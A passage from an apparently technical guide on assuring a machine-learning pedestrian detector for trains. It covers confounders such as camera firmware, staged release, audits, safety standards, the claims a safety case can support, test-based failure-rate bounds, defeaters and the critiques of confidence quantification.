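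Before approving version 3, the team could run the same raw sensor data through both versions and compare the detector's outputs. If the raw data are not available, the team could mount two cameras side by side, one running each version. People who are small or dim in the image should make up much of the test, because they are the hardest to detect. The detector would miss nearly all of them on version 3, so an afternoon of testing with a few volunteers could be enough to stop the release. Bishop and colleagues write that a team can still use the record of an earlier version if the team convincingly shows that the change has not reduced safety.

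Staged release limits the harm if this test misses something. Suppose the railway needs two weeks to investigate the first late detection and reverse the update. In that time, it should expect five or six more late detections if version 3 is on all 20 trains, but only about 0.3 if it is on one train.

But one train meets a person only once every five days, so the first late detection would take 50 days on average. The railway would have to wait nearly five months for a 95% chance of seeing one. A two-week trial on one train would probably find no late detections, and the railway might wrongly take that as evidence that the system is safe. Waymo's release was in limited use for several weeks before it reached most of the fleet, yet the company knows of no school bus event from those weeks.

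Stages also help when a fleet grows. Bishop and colleagues describe five vehicles that run for two years without a failure, which gives 95% confidence in a long failure-free period ahead. If the operator then adds ten vehicles a month, the larger fleet accumulates operating time faster, and the confidence extends only ten months ahead. Adding three a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months. Zhao and colleagues suggest restricting how a system operates at first and relaxing the restrictions as confidence grows. The railway could, for instance, run updated trains more slowly until they have their own record.

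Change control covers only changes that the railway makes. The railway has to rely on monitoring for other changes, such as walkers starting to wear different clothes or a town replacing the street lights beside the line.

### Recording more and auditing again

Every image that a train saves should include the firmware version and camera settings, even if nobody suspects that they matter. Cameras often record these details automatically. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* used the information stored with medical images to compare 498 systems in the UK, and found a range of software versions and processing settings. It shows that a large organisation can collect this kind of data about equipment already in use, though it didn't measure the effect on AI.

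A new column is informative only if its values vary. While all the trains run firmware version 2, firmware has a utility of zero in the service data, so an audit of two years of service images would find no problem with it. To make the version vary, the railway could record some scenes with a second camera that runs different firmware and does not control the train.

Once late detections have drawn attention to firmware, the team should also repeat the audit of the training data. If the maintenance logs don't record the old firmware versions, the team can train a network to recognise them from the images.

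Retraining on service images can create new confounders. If the team adds hundreds of pictures of people the detector missed, all taken on firmware version 3, and new pictures of empty track from the two years on version 2, firmware will again be linked to the label, this time in the other direction. New data need an audit before anyone trains on them.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448 covers road vehicle hazards that arise without any part breaking, including those caused by a detector that learned the wrong thing. Under this standard, manufacturers are to set up a field monitoring process before release, use it to look for previously unknown hazards and triggering conditions, and assess and deal with what they find. ISO/PAS 8800 adds measures for AI systems in operation, including monitoring their performance and checking changes, such as retraining, before they are released.

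UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show when a claim in the safety case may no longer hold. Bishop and colleagues note that the safety case under UL 4600 is a document to update with feedback from operation.

None of the three was written for trains, but the railway could borrow the idea of an indicator. Before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared, five of the practitioners Heyn and colleagues interviewed said that the standards they used gave no suitable guidance on developing machine-learning models. Choosing good indicators still takes judgement. The railway should calculate the rate of late detections separately for each firmware version, camera model and software release, because a trial of version 3 on one train would raise a single fleet-wide rate by only half a percentage point. It should also set a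 minimum number of encounters for each before treating it as safe.

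## What the assurance argument can claim

The railway now has an audit, a fault tree, its reviewers' lists, test results and a plan for monitoring. It must still state what they show in a sentence that an assessor can accept or reject. It could make any of four claims, which need very different evidence.

| Claim | What the railway would write | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| No confounders | The training data contain no confounders | A check of every variable that leaves a trace in an image, including those nobody has thought of |
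| Threshold | No recorded attribute exceeds the set thresholds | The audit results |
| Process | The team searched for confounders by a defined process and treated each one it found | The fault tree, the reviewers' lists, and a record of each action and retest |
| Failure rate | Any confounder that remains will not make the detector react too late to more than 1% of people, at 95% confidence and under stated assumptions | Tests on independently collected data, and support for the assumptions |

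### Why nobody can support the no-confounders claim

The images and labels cannot support the claim that the data has no unrecorded confounders, because the files could be identical whether firmware or movement caused the smear. The metadata can rule out only the variables it records. Experts can add to the list of variables, but they cannot show that it is complete.

The claim is also probably false, even for carefully collected data. If 20 cameras are split evenly between two firmware versions and ten are chosen at random to film people, there is an 18% chance that at least seven of the ten have the same version. If the cameras also differ in nine other ways, such as lens batch or mounting bracket, and each difference independently splits the fleet in half, there is an 86% chance that at least one of the ten differences is that lopsided.

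Most such links would do no harm, because the detector wouldn't use them or they would never change. A safety case doesn't need to show that they are absent.

### Why the threshold and process claims are weaker than they sound

The audit can fully support the threshold claim, but that claim covers only the recorded attributes, and a reader may take it to cover more. If the utility threshold were 0.05 bits, for example, the firmware confounder would push the site column over it only if site matched firmware in at least 66% of images. To argue from the threshold claim to safety, the team would have to add that every harmful unrecorded confounder has a recorded proxy that matches it at least that closely, which nobody can check for a confounder the team hasn't identified.

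The process claim describes what people did. A team that searches for one afternoon and finds nothing has satisfied it, so the claim also needs a measure of how good the search was, such as the share of planted confounders that the reviewers found. Saying that a confounder was "treated" also requires evidence. When the team reweighted its images by site, site no longer appeared to be associated with the label, but firmware still matched the label in 83% of the images.

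A team that wants to finish its safety case has a reason not to search hard for unrecorded confounders. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) names confirmation bias as a weakness of current practice, along with assurance that starts after the design is finished and safety cases treated only as paperwork. It proposes improving the process rather than introducing a new notation, and having developers look for ways the system may be unsafe.

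### What the failure-rate claim rests on

The failure-rate claim allows confounders to remain, and limits the harm they can do. It is possible to make such a claim without knowing what they are:

failure rate in service ≤ k × failure rate in the test

Here k is the largest factor by which any kind of encounter is more common in service than in the test. The inequality holds because, at worst, all the failures occur in the kind of encounter whose frequency rises by that factor.

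Suppose a second crew films 600 independent encounters with people, half on each firmware version, and the detector recognises everyone in time. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate in the test, at 95% confidence. If the operator then moves every camera to version 1, encounters on that version become twice as common as in the test, so k is 2 and the upper bound on the failure rate in service is 1%. This bound also holds if the cameras differ in a way nobody recorded, provided k is at most 2.

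| Largest increase in any kind of encounter (k) | Encounters without a failure needed for a 1% target |
|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 300 |
| 2 | 600 |
| 4 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 3,000 |
| A kind that the test did not include | No number is enough |

This test would expose the detector that relies on the firmware trace for small or dim figures. The detector would react too late to about 30 of the 600 people, and the team would reject it without needing to know about the firmware.

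Keeping k low is difficult because the effects of separate changes multiply. If every camera moves to version 1 and the share of encounters at night also rises from 25% to 50%, night encounters on version 1 become four times as common. The claim therefore depends on how the second crew collected its data and what changes later, but hardly at all on whether the training data are clean.

A team may be tempted to test less because it believes its training data are clean. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, gives a formula that would allow this:

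P(failure) = P(failure if the system has a fault) × (1 − P(no fault))

Suppose the railway is 90% confident that the detector relies on no confounder. It then only needs to show that a detector with a confounder would fail in at most 10% of encounters, which takes 30 encounters instead of 300, even with k at 1. But the 90% confidence reintroduces a form of the no-confounders claim. The resulting failure rate is also an average over the detectors that the team might have built, so if this one does rely on a confounder, it could miss 10% of people. Rushby writes that early nuclear regulators seemed to presume that a protection system was faulty and relied on extensive testing. The railway should likewise presume that there are unrecorded confounders and rely on extensive testing.

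### Assurance deficits and separate confidence arguments

The threshold and process claims can still help a reader decide how far to trust the rest of the case. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) recommends keeping such material out of the main safety argument, which contains only claims about how the system controls its hazards. A separate confidence argument gives the reasons for trusting each step. When engineers mix the two, the result tends to be long and rambling, and reviewers can easily overlook a missing part.

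In GSN, a black rectangle on a link marks an assurance claim point, where a confidence argument attaches. That argument may concern an inference, a piece of context such as the list of hazards, or a piece of evidence. For the train, the safety argument would include "the detector recognised all 600 people in time", and the confidence argument "the reviewers included a camera engineer".

Hawkins and colleagues define an assurance deficit as any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence. A confidence argument must persuade a sceptic that there are good reasons to believe the step, that the team has identified the deficits, and that the remaining deficits are acceptable.

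The template allows a deficit to be accepted either because the missing evidence would probably not have been unfavourable or because the safety argument would hold even if it were. In the insulin pump example, a word processor might have corrupted the design document. The team can point out that nobody has reported such faults and that tests of the finished pump would reveal an error in the document.

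The railway's missing firmware log is a deficit. The team filmed its volunteers just after an upgrade, so the log might well have been unfavourable, and the team can defend the gap only on the ground that the rest of the argument would still hold. The same is true of an unidentified confounder, because nobody can judge what a record of it would have shown. The failure-rate claim matters so much because it is designed to hold whether or not the confounder exists.

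Hawkins and colleagues also advise checking whether several lines of argument share a deficit. The held-out test score, the audit and the search for groups of errors all use the railway's first collection of images, so good results from all three are much weaker evidence than they appear.

A team can reduce a deficit by changing the system's design, restricting its operation, adding an independent line of argument or gathering more evidence. For the railway, this could mean adding a lidar, lowering the speed limit, commissioning a second film crew or extending the test. Hawkins and colleagues accept that a team can't normally remove every deficit, and suggest matching the effort to the risk each one poses.

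### Defeaters and the demand that nothing new could change the verdict

In eliminative argumentation, a team lists every reason it can find to doubt a claim, called defeaters, and grows more confident in the claim as it eliminates them. *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) describes a version by Goodenough and colleagues that scores a claim by the number of defeaters eliminated out of the number listed. A claim with three of its five defeaters eliminated scores 3/5, but this does not mean the claim has a 60% probability of being true.

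An assessor can learn little about unrecorded confounders from this score. A team that lists five possible confounders and eliminates them all scores higher (5/5) than a team that lists 40 and eliminates 38 (38/40), although the second team has probably done much more to make the train safe. The list itself is useful, but an assessor should not compare teams by their scores.

Rushby says an argument should be indefeasible, which requires more than a list. The team must have considered everything that can go wrong so thoroughly that "there is no new information that could change our assessment". Rushby treats this as the standard for justified belief, not as truth, which only an omniscient observer could know.

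The no-confounders claim can't meet that standard. A camera technician could overturn it by mentioning that firmware versions sharpen edges differently.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, require that no *credible* new information would change the assessment, and add that this does not amount to certainty. Doubts may remain if the team shows that their risk, judged from their likelihood and worst consequences, is negligible. Such doubts can include a missing or unknown part of the argument, so they can cover a confounder that nobody has identified. The team must also consider the combined effect of these doubts. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a program that checks software might be acceptable when 100 would not be.

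The word "credible" rules out far-fetched objections, but a camera update that changes the image is not far-fetched. The allowance for remaining doubts helps more, but it is hard to use here because nobody knows how likely an unnamed confounder is, and at worst the detector would miss everyone. Without some limit on the harm, the railway cannot justify calling that risk negligible. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, it would have to eliminate or mitigate a doubt whose risk is above the threshold.

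The failure-rate claim comes closer to meeting the standard. If someone discovers the firmware link after the test of 600 encounters, the verdict can stand, because the test included both versions in equal numbers. Learning that the trains will run version 3 would change the verdict, unless the claim already excluded other versions. The railway can therefore make its argument harder to defeat by narrowing the claim, without learning more about its training data.

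### Using subjective logic to discount a test result

Some researchers express the remaining doubt as a number. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) point out that it is often unclear how a metric for a machine-learning function relates to a safety requirement, and how much confidence the result deserves. Their method uses subjective logic, which distinguishes believing a claim is false from not knowing whether it is true.

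Herd and Burton explain how to turn a test result into an opinion with three parts that add up to 1. For r successes and s failures:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The train detector that uses the firmware trace for small or dim figures finds 990 of the 1,000 people in the held-out set. This gives a belief of 0.988, a disbelief of 0.010 and an uncertainty of 0.002. The expected recall, or share of people the detector finds, is the belief plus half the uncertainty, which is 98.9%. A smaller test with the same score would leave more uncertainty.

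The assessor then discounts the opinion according to how much they trust the test data. At 98% trust, they multiply belief and disbelief by 0.98 and add the amount removed to uncertainty. This lowers the expected recall to 97.9%.

When all the cameras run version 1, this detector actually finds 90% of people. The assessor would have to set trust at about 82% to reach that figure by discounting, and a clean audit gives no reason to choose 82% rather than 98%. Subjective logic lets the assessor state doubt explicitly and carry it through the calculation, but the size of the correction depends on that doubt, not on the strength of the confounder.

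The method is more informative when developers have data about the source of doubt. Fraunhofer's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety* lowers a measured recall of 98% to a conservative estimate of 96%, then to about 95% after adjusting for calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Developers can measure calibration on labelled images, but they have no measurement of a confounder they haven't identified.

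Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, apply the same logic to a whole argument. They ask how strongly the team believes that its assumptions hold, that the system is safe if they do, and that it is still safe if they don't. In ordinary probabilities:

P(safe) = P(assumptions hold) × P(safe if they hold) + P(they fail) × P(safe if they fail)

Suppose the railway treats its 95% statistical confidence as a degree of belief and is 90% confident in its assumptions. If the train has no protection when an assumption fails, overall confidence is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%. If a backup would keep the train within its target in half of those failures, overall confidence rises to about 91%. Herd and colleagues' example of such a backup is a traffic-sign reader that switches itself off when it detects that its assumptions no longer hold.

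A railway that reports "95% confidence" without stating its assumptions claims too much. It should either state them beside the figure or adjust the figure to account for its doubt about them.

### The case against confidence numbers, and the replies

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) note that probability theory and Bayesian networks are commonly used to carry uncertainty through an argument. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods for calculating confidence and found little evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice. Researchers had usually supported a method with one example that produced a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each example, then altered the inputs to look for an implausible answer, and found counterexamples for nine of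 the twelve methods.

One counterexample bears directly on confounders. It applies a method by Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng to an argument that a system is safe because the engineers have eliminated the hazards on a list. The calculated confidence in safety should depend heavily on whether the list is complete. Graydon and Holloway changed the confidence in the list and recalculated the confidence in safety. Bloomfield and Rushby later applied their own method to the same inputs, multiplying confidence in the list by the 90% confidence that the engineers dealt with the hazards on it.

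| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Confidence in safety, Zhao and colleagues' method | Confidence in safety, Bloomfield and Rushby's method |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 0.01% | 86.4% | 0.009% |

Under the older method, a team could be almost certain that its list was incomplete and still report 86% confidence in safety. Bloomfield and Rushby's figures are much more sensible. Bloomfield and Rushby add that nobody should calculate the last row, because their procedure checks whether an argument is logically sound before calculating confidence, and this argument would fail that check.

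In another counterexample, a claim rests on two supporting claims, one held with 95% confidence and the other with 50%. Averaging them gives 72.5%. If the analyst splits the stronger claim into ten parts and assigns each 95%, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because an argument usually divides naturally into parts and confidence in a smaller part should be lower.

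Their reply is less convincing for confounders. A list of possible confounders has no fixed length, so a team could split "weather" into rain, fog, snow and glare and clear each one with high confidence. Averaging confidence across the list would then make the single entry "anything not recorded" look unimportant. Bloomfield and Rushby's soundness check would catch this only if the assessor recognised that entry as a serious gap.

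Bloomfield and Rushby also defend numbers in general, because vague words can mislead. They cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. But they acknowledge that numbers can mislead too, as in the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' concerns about seals in cold weather. They recommend numbers as a supplement, for comparing arguments and deciding where more evidence would help most.

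The method handles Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, but this doesn't show that it works. For that, Graydon and Holloway ask for controlled experiments or historical studies. If a team is 99.9% confident in a list of possible confounders that leaves out firmware, the answer will be wrong even if the multiplication is correct.

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, published by researchers at Fraunhofer (2023), distinguishes three levels of uncertainty: doubt about a measured probability, doubt about whether the evidence is complete, and not knowing how the relevant parts of the world are related. It suggests that reliable numbers are impossible at the third level, where teams have to rely largely on qualitative judgement. The railway can estimate the chance that 600 successful encounters were luck, but not the chance that an unnamed confounder will appear.

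### EASA and the FDA

An aircraft or medical device also has to satisfy a regulator. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, report on a joint project between the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a company that develops flight-control software. Their development process includes an independent check that the team used its data correctly and that the data meet requirements such as completeness and representativeness. They also consider it essential to ensure that inputs in service fit the distribution identified during development.

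Both measures could miss an unrecorded confounder. The train images could meet every written requirement, and a monitor would probably not flag the images from version 3. The report is explicitly not binding advice from EASA.

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) worked on G-AUDIT, but that doesn't mean the FDA requires the audit or that a clean result is enough for approval. A developer should check the regulator's current guidance on bias before collecting data, and ask the regulator what evidence it expects about sources of bias that the records don't capture.

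### A short argument for the train

Suppose the railway has retrained its detector and a second crew has filmed 1,200 encounters at sites that supplied no training images. All 20 cameras filmed 60 encounters each, and the crew drew lots for the scenes and for which of the two firmware versions to use, with equal numbers on each. The detector recognised every person in time. The railway could then make this claim:

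> "If the assumptions below are true, we are 95% confident that detector version [number] will react too late in at most 1% of encounters with adults on the track. This claim covers the named routes, cameras on firmware version 1 or 2, and trains travelling at up to 50 km/h."

The main evidence is the test, which puts the late-detection rate in test conditions at no more than 0.25%. The confidence argument adds the audit, the fault tree, the reviewers' separate lists and the share of planted confounders they found.

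The claim needs three assumptions:

- No kind of encounter is more than four times as common in service as it was in the test. A move to a single firmware version uses up a factor of two, which leaves a factor of two for all other changes combined.
- The detector reacts to real people in the same way as it reacts to volunteers in similar scenes.
- The 1,200 encounters are independent enough to count separately.

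The team then looks for reasons to doubt the claim.

| Defeater | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The labelling tool may leave a trace that helps the detector | The test used files straight from the cameras, before anyone labelled them | Eliminated |
| The filming plan had rain in 5% of encounters, but service has it in 20% | The team changed the plan before filming so that rain made up 20% | Eliminated |
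| The test included no children | The claim covers only adults; a separate argument for children relies on the lidar and lower speeds near homes and schools | Outside this claim |
| A new firmware version could reach a train without approval | The train checks the version when it starts, and runs slowly if the version is not on the approved list | Mitigated |
| Only 300 volunteers took part, and each appeared four times | Earlier trials suggest that late detections depend on distance and light, not on the person | Partly answered |
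| An unrecorded condition could become much more common, or appear for the first time | Speed limits, the lidar, change control and monitoring limit the harm | Residual doubt |

An assessor should examine the volunteers most closely, because each one took part in four encounters. In the worst case, the detector would either succeed in all four encounters with a person or fail in all four, and the test would contain only 300 independent results. The upper bound in the test would rise from 0.25% to 1%, and the bound in service would be 4%. If the evidence from earlier trials is weak, the railway should recruit more volunteers before it makes the claim.

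The unrecorded condition needs its own statement, which should appear beside the claim rather than in an appendix:

> "We have not shown that the training data are free of confounders. An unrecorded condition could become more than four times as common as in our test, or one absent from the test could appear, and the detector might then react too late to more than 1% of people. We cannot estimate how likely this is. We will withdraw the claim and investigate if the firmware, lenses, mountings or image compression change without a new test, or if late detections exceed the monitoring limit."
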